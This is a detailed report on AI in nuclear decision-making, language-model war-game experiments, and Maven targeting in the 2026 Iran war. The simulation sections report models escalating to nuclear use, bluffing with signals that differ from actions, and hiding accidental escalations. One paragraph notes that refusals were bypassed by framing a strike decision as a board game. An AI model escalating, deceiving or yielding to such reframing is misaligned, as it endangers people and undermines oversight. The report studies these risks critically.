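| No way back | Applies only once someone acts | Applies | No |

The risk of hidden errors depends most on the type of AI. Engineers can inspect a fixed rule, but a model trained on millions of examples may provide no usable explanation of its answer. A language model can also produce a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached its conclusion. Shanahan considers even the most advanced language models too unreliable and opaque for intelligence analysis that informs nuclear decisions. Hays wants systems that can show their reasoning in steps, but accepts that this gets harder as systems become more capable.

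Experiments on automation bias provide good evidence that people defer to automated systems in other kinds of work. SIPRI (2025) adds that an opaque recommendation can push a decision-maker towards acting, which is more dangerous than a bias towards waiting when the action is a nuclear strike. People can also trust a system too little, as in the Chinese worry about distrust. An officer who has seen a system fail may ignore it when it is right.

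Hays illustrates the danger of speed with the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The records of the ship's advanced automated combat system showed the airliner climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The case is good evidence that time pressure leads to terrible mistakes. It is poor evidence that people trust machines too much, because the crew would have done better to rely on the system's display.

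Nuclear history has no example of rival AI systems provoking each other, so the fourth premise rests on theory and on examples from other fields. On 6 May 2010, trading programs reacting to one another helped drive American share prices down by about 9%, and prices recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Exchanges later cancelled some of the worst trades. Two military systems could get into a similar loop if one treated the other's precautions as preparations for attack and recommended precautions of its own. If the systems were only advisory, people would have to act on each recommendation, which would give them chances to break the loop if they noticed it.

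The fifth premise is almost indisputable, since commanders can recall bombers but not launched missiles. But it applies to strikes, and most advice can be corrected. For an advisory system, the argument holds only if an error passes unnoticed through every check before the launch.

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because they cover how AI could cause a disaster but not the disasters it might prevent. People also make hidden errors, defer to confident colleagues and misread their rivals. To show that AI would make things worse, critics have to compare it with the existing system, which has had several false alarms. This is easiest to show for AI that can launch weapons, because it removes people who have caught false alarms before, and much harder for a tool that gives those people better information.

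### The case for using AI

Supporters first point out that satellites, radars and intelligence agencies collect far more data than officers can examine in a few minutes, so someone or something has to select what they see. This selection now depends on older software and tired people, and supporters say that leaving good AI out of it would also carry risks.

*AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US research institute, extends this to predicting an enemy's behaviour. It says that nuclear strategy is fundamentally about anticipating how an adversary will respond, and that if AI systems can do this better than people, "then it's irresponsible not to use them". Commanders would treat the forecast as one input and still make the decisions.

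This argument assumes that a model can predict nuclear crises and wars well, which nobody can check because there have been few nuclear crises and no nuclear war between two nuclear powers. Supporters can fairly answer that leaders already consult human experts, who have the same problem. But advisers usually disagree, which helps a leader see how uncertain the matter is. A single forecast with a precise percentage could hide this uncertainty. Running several independently trained models and showing where they conflict would help.

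Supporters also cite ageing equipment as a reason to use AI. The old systems are becoming harder to maintain, and the military is replacing them with digital ones whether or not it adds AI. Some critics would prefer to keep the old systems, which are slow but isolated and well understood. Digital networks have more openings for hackers, who increasingly use AI, so supporters conclude that the new system will need AI to defend it. Hays agrees that AI could strengthen the system, but warns that the AI would also be a target.

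Supporters also think faster analysis could give leaders more time. Hays suggests that the conference calls could then last longer and include more people. Critics who expect the military to use the saved time to decide sooner can point to Cotton's promise to "accelerate" decisions. Hays shares this concern and recommends putting resilience and redundancy ahead of speed. He also recommends designing displays that present several options, including diplomatic ones, with the costs of each, so that a leader isn't choosing only between launching and not launching.

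The argument about communications is probably the strongest. A president who fears that an attack will cut the links to American forces has a reason to launch before the attack lands. If AI made those links more likely to survive, the president could wait. This use is harder to criticize because the software would protect a human order without influencing its content. The best objection is that rerouting could leave someone out of a call, but engineers could reduce that risk by forbidding the software to remove anyone.

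These exchanges suggest judging each use of AI separately. Hays groups the uses by risk. Maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring are low-risk. Sorting information for command centres and routing messages are in the middle. The highest category includes launching without human approval and opaque threat assessments that drive a decision to launch on warning. Herbert Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, takes a similar view. He expects gains in areas such as planning and predictive maintenance, but wants to put avoiding catastrophe before efficiency.

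### The proposal for an automated response

In 2019 two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in War on the Rocks that the United States might need a "dead hand" of its own. New weapons such as hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president no time to respond to an attack. They suggested an AI system that would detect an attack, select a response and direct the nuclear forces, using decisions made in advance.

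Lowther and McGiffin could say that humans would still be in control in one sense, since people would choose the responses beforehand, in calm conditions. A president with five minutes to decide might choose worse. An automatic response would also remove any temptation for an enemy to kill the president in order to prevent retaliation.

But nobody can write instructions for every case. An attack might be accidental, much smaller than expected, or from an unknown country. A president could take such facts into account, but a system following earlier decisions could do so only if someone had foreseen them. False alarms would also become far more dangerous. Perimeter, as former officers describe it, waited for nuclear explosions and then left the decision to a crew. A system built to beat a fast attack would have to act before any explosions, relying on sensor data, which have been wrong before.

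Critics add that American submarines could retaliate even after a surprise attack, so the country does not need to respond within minutes. Supporters can reply that submarines are little use if no one survives to give the order, but there are less drastic ways to solve that problem. The United States already has command aircraft and alternative command centres. In Britain, the prime minister writes letters telling submarine captains what to do if all communication is lost. As in the American proposal, the decision is made in advance, but a person carries it out, after a long loss of contact and with a chance to check whether Britain still exists.

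Automation might still appeal to a government that wants its threats to be believed. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An enemy may doubt that a president would start a nuclear war over an ally's territory, but cannot hope that fear will stop an automated launch. The difficulty of stopping such a system makes the threat both effective and dangerous. The threat works only if the enemy knows about the system and believes that it functions. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War, so the system could do little to deter the United States.

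The US government has not adopted the proposal, and its stated policy requires a human to make the decision.

### Influence long before a launch decision

Even with a rule about who orders a launch, AI could influence what that person believes. At CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* event, the moderator described an emerging view that AI will influence nuclear decisions "whether decision-makers realize it or not". Shanahan's worry about false confidence is mainly about this kind of influence.

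AI could influence a nuclear decision through a series of ordinary tasks, even if a human makes the final decision, as the policy requires. Image software might label some trucks at a Russian base as possible missile launchers. An analyst might then ask a language model to summarise the day's reports, and the summary might leave out the word "possible". A planning tool would then treat the launchers as a fact and rank a more aggressive option higher. By the time an adviser briefed the president, nobody would mention AI, because the programs were used several offices away.

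Small error rates can add up in a chain of steps. If a conclusion depends on four steps, each right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, all four will be right only about 66% of the time. If each office passes on its result with 90% confidence, the president may hear "90%" when the true figure is much lower.

AI could increase nuclear risk even if it is kept out of the nuclear command system. SIPRI warned in 2025 that AI in conventional forces could shorten the time for decisions in a crisis and so increase the risk of miscalculation. Shanahan thinks language models may be a more immediate danger than people assume, because US government agencies are already testing them for everyday work. He is also concerned about AI agents, because he argues that it is easier to give an agent a task than to make sure it never does something forbidden.

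Leaders have always relied on analysts they never meet, and people also leave qualifications out of summaries. But if analysts in three agencies all use the same model, their reports may contain the same error and still look independent, as the screens did in 1979.

Shanahan recommends that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments behind nuclear options. He also wants studies of how AI in other systems could influence nuclear decisions, and wants them started before a crisis leaves no time for them. A label saying only that AI was used would soon lose its value if it appeared on almost every document. A more useful disclosure would record which conclusions depend on AI, which model produced them, and what evidence supports them independently of AI.

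## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of invented countries in a simulation to see how they would behave in a crisis. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base from OpenAI, Claude 2 from Anthropic and Llama-2 Chat from Meta, according to Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, a reposted Politico article. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Most of the models escalated, and some got into arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

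That experiment had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have been more careful. Lamparth and colleagues compared the two by giving a crisis between the United States and China to 107 national-security experts and to language models that simulated teams of players. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when details of the scenario changed. The simulated players also acted much the same whatever personality the researchers gave them, and they agreed with each other more readily than real advisers do. But the crisis offered no nuclear options, so the comparison does not show whether people would have been slower to use nuclear weapons.

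### Kenneth Payne's tournament

For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran a tournament in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers. The countries were loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

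In each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced what it intended to do (the signal) and chose what it would actually do (the action), so a player could bluff. Both actions took effect at the same time, and players saw each other's signals only in the following turn. They could see the opponent's last five signals and actions. Serious betrayals stayed on a separate record for longer, and their weight fell by about 15% a turn.

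The players chose from an escalation ladder of 30 options. They saw only descriptions, but Payne gave each option a number:

| Level | Option |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure |
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
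| 450 | Strike a military target with a tactical nuclear weapon |
| 850 | Threaten major cities and demand surrender |
| 1,000 | Attack the enemy's capital and population centres |

The player with the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Payne also gave each nuclear-level action a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe than the player had chosen, and only that player learned it was an accident.

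### What happened in 95% of the games

Press accounts have used the figure of 95% for different results. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it for signalling, which means threatening or preparing to use nuclear weapons. In the paper, at least one side did this in all 21 games, and both sides did it in 95% of them. Payne also reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. The 95% figure is therefore correct for both mutual signalling and tactical use, each of which occurred in 20 of the 21 games.

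The only game without tactical nuclear use was one that GPT-5.2 played against itself, in a crisis about keeping allies' trust. It lasted all 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

A game counts towards these totals even if only one of its two players crossed the line. The rates for each model are lower:

| Model | Signalling | Tactical use | Strategic threat | Strategic war |
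|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so the table implies that models reached the level of tactical use in 32 of 42 plays, or 76%.

Even "tactical use" may overstate what some players did. Payne counts anything at 450 or above as tactical use, which seems to include threats to destroy cities by players that had not fired a nuclear weapon. He mentions three such threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those were in three separate games and no strike followed in any of them, nuclear strikes would still have occurred in 17 of the 21 games, or 81%.

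Full strategic war was rare. Gemini chose it once, in a scenario in which each side was told the other was about to launch a surprise attack. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because accidents escalated the actions it had chosen, which were a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other.

### Why no model gave way

Players sometimes reduced the violence, but in about 650 choices, no player chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest option they chose was to return to the starting positions, which they did 45 times.

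Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules of the game also explain much of the result. A player who conceded would normally lose territory, which was the only thing the game counted, and would gain nothing from peace. The scenarios added to this pressure. In the one about allies, for example, the instructions included a warning that backing down would make the allies reconsider their commitments. A real president would also have cities to protect and might accept a humiliation to save them.

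The rules can't explain everything, however, because GPT-5.2 often held back even when this meant losing. It lost all four of its games without a deadline against the other two models. In its reasoning during those games, it repeatedly treated avoiding nuclear escalation as at least as important as recovering territory.

Threats seldom made an opponent back down. The opponent de-escalated in the next turn after 25% of the 268 actions at the level of nuclear signalling or above. For actions at the level of tactical use, Payne gives 18% in one place and 14% (four cases out of 28) in another. The opponent de-escalated after 27% of the 285 explicit threats he counted of the form "if you do this, we will do that".

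Payne concludes that nuclear threats provoked opponents more often than they deterred them. That may be right, but he does not report how often opponents de-escalated after ordinary military actions. If they did so only 10% of the time, the 25% rate after nuclear threats would suggest that the threats worked quite well. He also counts a threat as a failure if the opponent carried on as before. But a threat to retaliate against a nuclear strike has worked if the strike never comes, even if the conventional war continues.

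The accidents may be more relevant to a real crisis. They happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no player told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the instructions suggested considering it. Opponents then took the accidents as deliberate. They might not have believed an explanation anyway, since the players had good reason to distrust each other. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time. Claude usually did what it had announced at low levels of escalation, but often went further once the conflict became more serious.

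### GPT-5.2 with a deadline

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 ended after 12 to 20 turns, depending on the scenario, and whoever held more territory at that point won. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two kinds of game:

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Median of its highest action in each game | 175 | 900 |
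| Games in which it reached tactical use | 17% | 100% |

In one game over mineral deposits, the model was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". It then launched a tactical nuclear strike and won.

Payne thinks the model's training may explain this. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters may prefer diplomatic answers. He thinks this could bias a model strongly toward restraint until it is about to lose. He admits he can't prove this without access to OpenAI's training data.

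The games with and without a deadline also used different scenarios. Those without one were about allies and shifts in power, while those with one included a threatened first strike and an attempt to overthrow the government. The first-strike scenario included the statement "Success requires decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. But he reports that GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, which is some evidence that the time limit itself mattered.

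The game also stops at the deadline, so if a player fires a nuclear weapon on the last turn, the opponent cannot retaliate and nobody has to live in the country afterwards. After a real ultimatum expires, the enemy still has its missiles. The result is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.2's caution depended on the situation, but much weaker evidence that it would recommend a nuclear strike before a real deadline.

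### Tests of newer models

Two studies from August 2026 tested several newer models, though neither repeated Payne's tournament. Jensen and colleagues, from the research institute CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and asked eight models to recommend what a country should do. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which real country was making the decision and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios.

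The models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of their answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. They recommended threatening to use them in 8–22% of answers, depending on the model. GPT-5.2 was also in Payne's tournament, where it reached tactical nuclear use in every game with a deadline, so how cautious a model looks can depend greatly on the test.

Part of the difference comes from what each study counts. A model that rarely recommends nuclear use could still do so at some point in a long crisis. A game in Payne's tournament had about 31 choices on average, counting both players. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of all games would include at least one. That is well below Payne's 95%, so the design of his game, or the way the conflict escalated from turn to turn, probably mattered too.

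Jensen and colleagues found that the models were also inconsistent. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. This difference is not necessarily bias, since a good adviser would take into account that countries have different nuclear policies.

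Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, set a harsher test. Nine models advised a country with nuclear weapons that was competing with a country that had none. Touchent wrote the first nine rounds in advance, so each model made only the final choice. Launching guaranteed victory and carried no risk of retaliation. The instructions said that the country's leaders expected to win, and they did not mention civilians. Each model faced three versions of the situation, 30 times each:

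| Model and language | Losing badly | Level | Already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, English | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1, English | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, English | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, English | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Japanese | 90% | 17% | 0% |

The percentages show how often each model recommended a launch. GPT-5.2 recommended one every time in English, even when its side would have won anyway. Opus 4.6 recommended one only when its side was losing. Sonnet 4.6 recommended far fewer launches in Japanese than in English in the two situations where its side was not losing, but most of the models that nearly always recommended a launch in English also did so in Japanese.

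The wording of the request could matter just as much. When Touchent told Sonnet 4.6 to do all its reasoning in English, the share of launches by the side already winning rose from 40% to 93%, even though the questions were already in English. The share was 37% when the instruction was to reason in Japanese instead.

Several models, particularly Sonnet, refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about a nuclear strike, so he presented the decision as a move in a board game. His launch rates therefore come from models that had been told it was a game, and they probably overstate how often the same models would recommend a strike if asked directly. They also show that presenting a request differently can get past a refusal.

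### Where the escalation comes from

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to treating these experiments as war games. Militaries use war games to study human judgement. Players bring their careers, fears and professional habits to the game, and the discussion afterwards helps explain their decisions. Panda and Reddie think a game between language models produces information about the models but very little about how people would fight a nuclear war.

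Panda and Reddie also think the escalation is unsurprising, because models learn from what people have written about nuclear strategy. Much of that writing is about threats, resolve and how to win, and less of it is about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on being believed, while officials' private doubts seldom reach the training data. Panda and Reddie therefore suggest that strategists should write more about restraint, partly so that future models will learn from it.

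Nobody has tested whether that would work. Touchent's results give it some indirect support, since he thinks models reasoning in Japanese may draw on writing that pays more attention to the victims of nuclear weapons. But he could not inspect the training data, and none of the models mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki.

League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore, suspect that escalation comes from the goals of the game instead. For *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), they had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries with a long-running border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. They also avoided war after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

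This result is useful because the change in goals came with a large change in behaviour. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they stress that this is too few to settle the question. Their players could also write any move they liked, while Payne's had to choose from a list, which may be another reason the results differ. League and Dawson propose running a few hundred games with a single model, varying the goals and the type of move separately.

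Goals don't fully explain the models' behavior either. In Touchent's test, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had the same instructions and the same chance of victory, yet one always launched from a level position and the other never did. Some difference between the models must also matter, whether it comes from the text they learned from or from later training.

Leo Keay thinks abstract games reveal little about how a real conflict would escalate. His *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, describes simulations of more concrete conflicts, including a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider war involving Russia in 2035. He gives a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from earlier war games, has it weigh escalation against restraint, and repeats the process hundreds of times. In these simulations,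 a side tends to use nuclear weapons when it is about to lose the conventional war in the region, well before its survival is at stake. Nuclear use usually stays limited, and the war most often ends in a stalemate, a pause or bargaining.

These scenarios are much closer to what military planners study, but RUSI gives no figures and does not name the model. Keay reports that exercises with human players led to similar conclusions. This agreement is less reassuring because the model was already working from war-game lessons and may partly have repeated what people had concluded before. League and Dawson found a clear case of such repetition in a set of Napoleonic war games, where the AI playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the situation in the game.

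People also escalate in war games. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American exercise that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The exercise shocked participants and helped turn US policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled. Researchers would need to put models and people through the same nuclear crisis to show that models are more dangerous, and neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players.

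### Advice and launch decisions

Payne ran the tournament to learn how language models reason before they are used in combat decisions. He doesn't expect anyone to give them control of nuclear weapons, but he writes in *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) that they are starting to support human strategists and will soon play a part in combat decisions at lower levels of conflict. He also hopes to use them to explore theories of deterrence in thousands of simulated crises, provided researchers first establish where the models reason like people and where they don't.

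The rates in these games are a poor guide to the chance of a real nuclear launch. In Payne's tournament, a model's choice took effect immediately. In a real crisis, someone on a military staff would have to take a model's recommendation to strike seriously and pass it on, and a leader would have to agree. None of these experiments measured how people respond to such advice. Automation bias could make them too ready to accept it, but people are also most likely to question advice to start a nuclear war.

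A model's advice could have more influence when it seems reasonable. Jensen and colleagues found that the models recommended nuclear threats far more often than nuclear use, and an official might accept a threat as a moderate option. If the other government then took the threat as preparation for an attack, the crisis would become more dangerous even though nobody had recommended a launch.

There is better evidence that a model's advice depends on how the question is worded. Suppose two officers consult the same model about the same standoff. One asks how to regain the lost territory by Friday, and the other asks what the options are. The experiments suggest the first could get much more aggressive advice, because the question includes a goal and a deadline. Neither officer would necessarily realise that the wording had affected the advice.

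Military staff could guard against this by asking the same question several times in different words, but consistent answers could still be wrong. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers about escalation and recommended nuclear use most often. A military would also need to test the exact system it planned to use, because extra instructions or documents could change the advice.

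It would be even more useful to measure how a model's advice affects people's decisions. Researchers could give experienced officers a simulated crisis, let a randomly chosen half consult a model, and compare the two groups' decisions, much as uplift trials compare novices with and without AI. The trial might find that officers ignore aggressive advice, or that a model helps them notice options they would have missed. Jensen and colleagues recommend collecting experts' answers to their scenarios and studying how people and models work together.

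## AI targeting support in the 2026 Iran war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, gives some public evidence of what happens when officers act on large numbers of AI recommendations. The campaign used conventional weapons, but its planners were short of time and relied on software to sort intelligence, as officers might in a nuclear crisis.

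### How Maven works

The main AI system in the campaign was the Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. Google was the first AI contractor, but more than 3,000 of its employees signed a protest letter in 2018, and the company did not renew the contract. Palantir later became the main contractor, and Maven grew from a tool for labelling images into one that helps plan attacks.

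Aalok Mehta of CSIS calls Maven "essentially an overlay" because it combines data from many separate sources, including satellite images, sensor readings, intelligence on enemy troops and information on where forces are deployed. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* reports more than 150 data feeds, including intercepted communications. When a user sees a possible threat, Maven can turn it into a proposed target, compare the weapons available and give a commander options for attacking it.

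According to Airwars, which tracks civilian harm, the first public American statement about Maven's part in particular strikes came in February 2024. An official at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs operations in the Middle East, said Maven had helped identify targets in Iraq and Syria. She was describing computer vision, which recognises objects in images.

Language models came later. Anthropic and Palantir announced in November 2024 that they would offer Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies. By the time of the Iran war, Claude let people query Maven in ordinary language. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* reports that Claude also ranked targets by importance and assessed the effects of strikes.

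People still approve each target. Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven* lists intelligence analysts, satellite-image specialists, target planners, lawyers and commanders among those involved in targeting one site hit on the first day. Maven is therefore a decision-support system, although it can influence nearly everything those people see.

### A thousand targets in a day

US officials have confirmed that AI played a large part in the campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. A Centcom spokesman said AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster".

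*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by the end of the first month, an average of more than 400 a day.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That is close to the number struck, but Claude did not necessarily discover these targets. Militaries keep lists of possible targets for years, so a model can recommend a site that people listed long before the model existed.

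Much of the time saved was in preparation. Berliner Zeitung reports that staff in earlier conflicts needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, and that Maven cut much of this work to minutes. Planners re-examined and approved more than 1,000 possible targets within days, where they would once have had weeks or months. Republic World reports that in exercises, 20 soldiers using Maven did work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Exercises are usually more orderly than war, so the comparison probably overstates how much labour Maven saves in combat.

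Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations, said that one AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft", according to *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026).

The number of targets struck is a poor measure of success in the war. Nearly nine months after it began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that used the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Maven helps officers find and attack more targets, but it does not show whether attacking them will end the war.

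### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg, in an investigation also published by the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. It called the strike the deadliest American targeting error for children this century.

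Reports of the death toll differ. In March The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, and Klare later put the toll at over 170. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the local prosecutor's April count as 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents. The prosecutor listed 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils, although many news reports describe a girls' school.

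President Trump said on 7 March, without giving evidence, that Iran was responsible. The next day, according to ProPublica, the investigative group Bellingcat said it had authenticated video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school. The United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. Stewart and Ali had already reported, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, that American military investigators thought their own forces were probably responsible. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation.

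A fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The finding is not binding, and the White House dismissed it.

The Pentagon had nearly finished its own report on the school strike months earlier. In October, officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Bills in both houses of Congress would require its release, but there was no sign of publication by late November. Most of what the public knows about the investigation comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Many other outlets have repeated their account, which makes it look better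 confirmed than it is.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. By 2017, new walls and entrances separated it from the rest of the site. A satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. However, the main American targeting database still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

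An American analyst noticed and recorded the changes in 2019, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. But the system the analyst used was not connected to the targeting database, so the note never reached the planners. Others reviewed the building in later years without correcting the entry.

NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* also cites a New York Times report that planners used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. But the playground markings were visible from space more than seven years before the strike, so the images may have been older than reported, or they may have shown a school that nobody recognised.

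The outdated entry went into Maven with the other possible targets, and the site was among those recommended for the first day. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to detect old or conflicting information, officials told Bloomberg. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing suggested its software was at fault.

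Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* describes another missing check. The Pentagon has teams that map where civilians are and suggest less dangerous ways to carry out an attack, but it cut their staff before the war. None of the teams' members reviewed the Minab site.

### What is still unproven about AI's role

Investigators reportedly concluded that overreliance on AI contributed to the strike. That conclusion concerns how people used Maven, and there is no public evidence that Maven malfunctioned, that Claude picked out the school, or that any AI system mistook the children for soldiers.

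In March Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that the early rush to blame AI had been wrong. This conflicts less with the later Bloomberg account than the headline suggests. People failed to update the database and approved the target, but if some of them checked less carefully because they thought Maven would catch mistakes, the software still affected the outcome, even while working as its makers intended.

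It is also unclear whether the strike would have happened without AI. The database would still have been wrong. The White House had ordered an overwhelming attack, and planners with older tools might have rushed through the same list or copied it unchanged. But they might also have had to leave less important sites for later, which would have given someone more time to look at Minab. The full report might partly answer this question if it shows when the site was added to the first day's list and what each reviewer saw.

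### The same errors with and without AI

American forces have made similar mistakes without AI. In 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners had put a Yugoslav arms agency in the wrong place on a map and their databases did not show the embassy's current address. In August 2021 an American drone crew in Kabul mistook an aid worker for an attacker and killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

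| Source of error | Without AI | How AI could make it worse | How AI could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old data | Planners rely on an outdated entry | It spreads the entry faster and makes it look current | It compares the entry with newer images |
| Misidentification | An analyst mistakes one object for another | It repeats one mistake across many images | It gives the analyst a second opinion |
| Hurried review | Staff approve targets they have barely examined | It produces longer lists | It does routine work and leaves more time for checking |

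Officials' statements about Minab are consistent with old data and hurried review. They are less consistent with misidentification by image software, because the wrong label was already in the database, but such misidentification is still a real danger elsewhere. Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, show that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software may have improved since then.

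### What approval is worth at speed

Human approval adds safety only if the reviewer could notice a mistake and has time to look for one. Suppose 20 reviewers work 12 hours a day for four days on 1,000 targets. They have 960 working hours, or about 58 minutes per target. If each target needs four specialists, each has less than 15 minutes to study the images, look for newer information and consider who might be inside. These numbers are invented, but they show how a list can become too long to check even if nobody skips a step.

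Several approvals also provide less protection when they all depend on the same information. A lawyer may check whether attacking a military base is legal, and a commander may check whether the base is important, but both may rely on the same database entry that lists the site as a base. If the site is actually a school, both can do their jobs properly without discovering the error.

Maven could make this harder to notice by showing satellite images, intelligence and a database label on one screen. A user might assume that the sources agree even if nobody has compared them. The reported expectations of Centcom's staff may be an example of automation bias.

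The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. That is sensible, but they need a reason to suspect a recommendation. Showing them on screen the date of the latest image and when someone last confirmed what a target building was used for would help much more than a general instruction to be careful.

### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

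*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, tested how people use advice in a military task. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Participants could receive advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and the researchers varied how competent they said the adviser was. This let them see when people changed their answers to follow the advice.

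People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Participants' reliance also depended on how hard the task was, how much they trusted AI in general and how the researchers had described the adviser.

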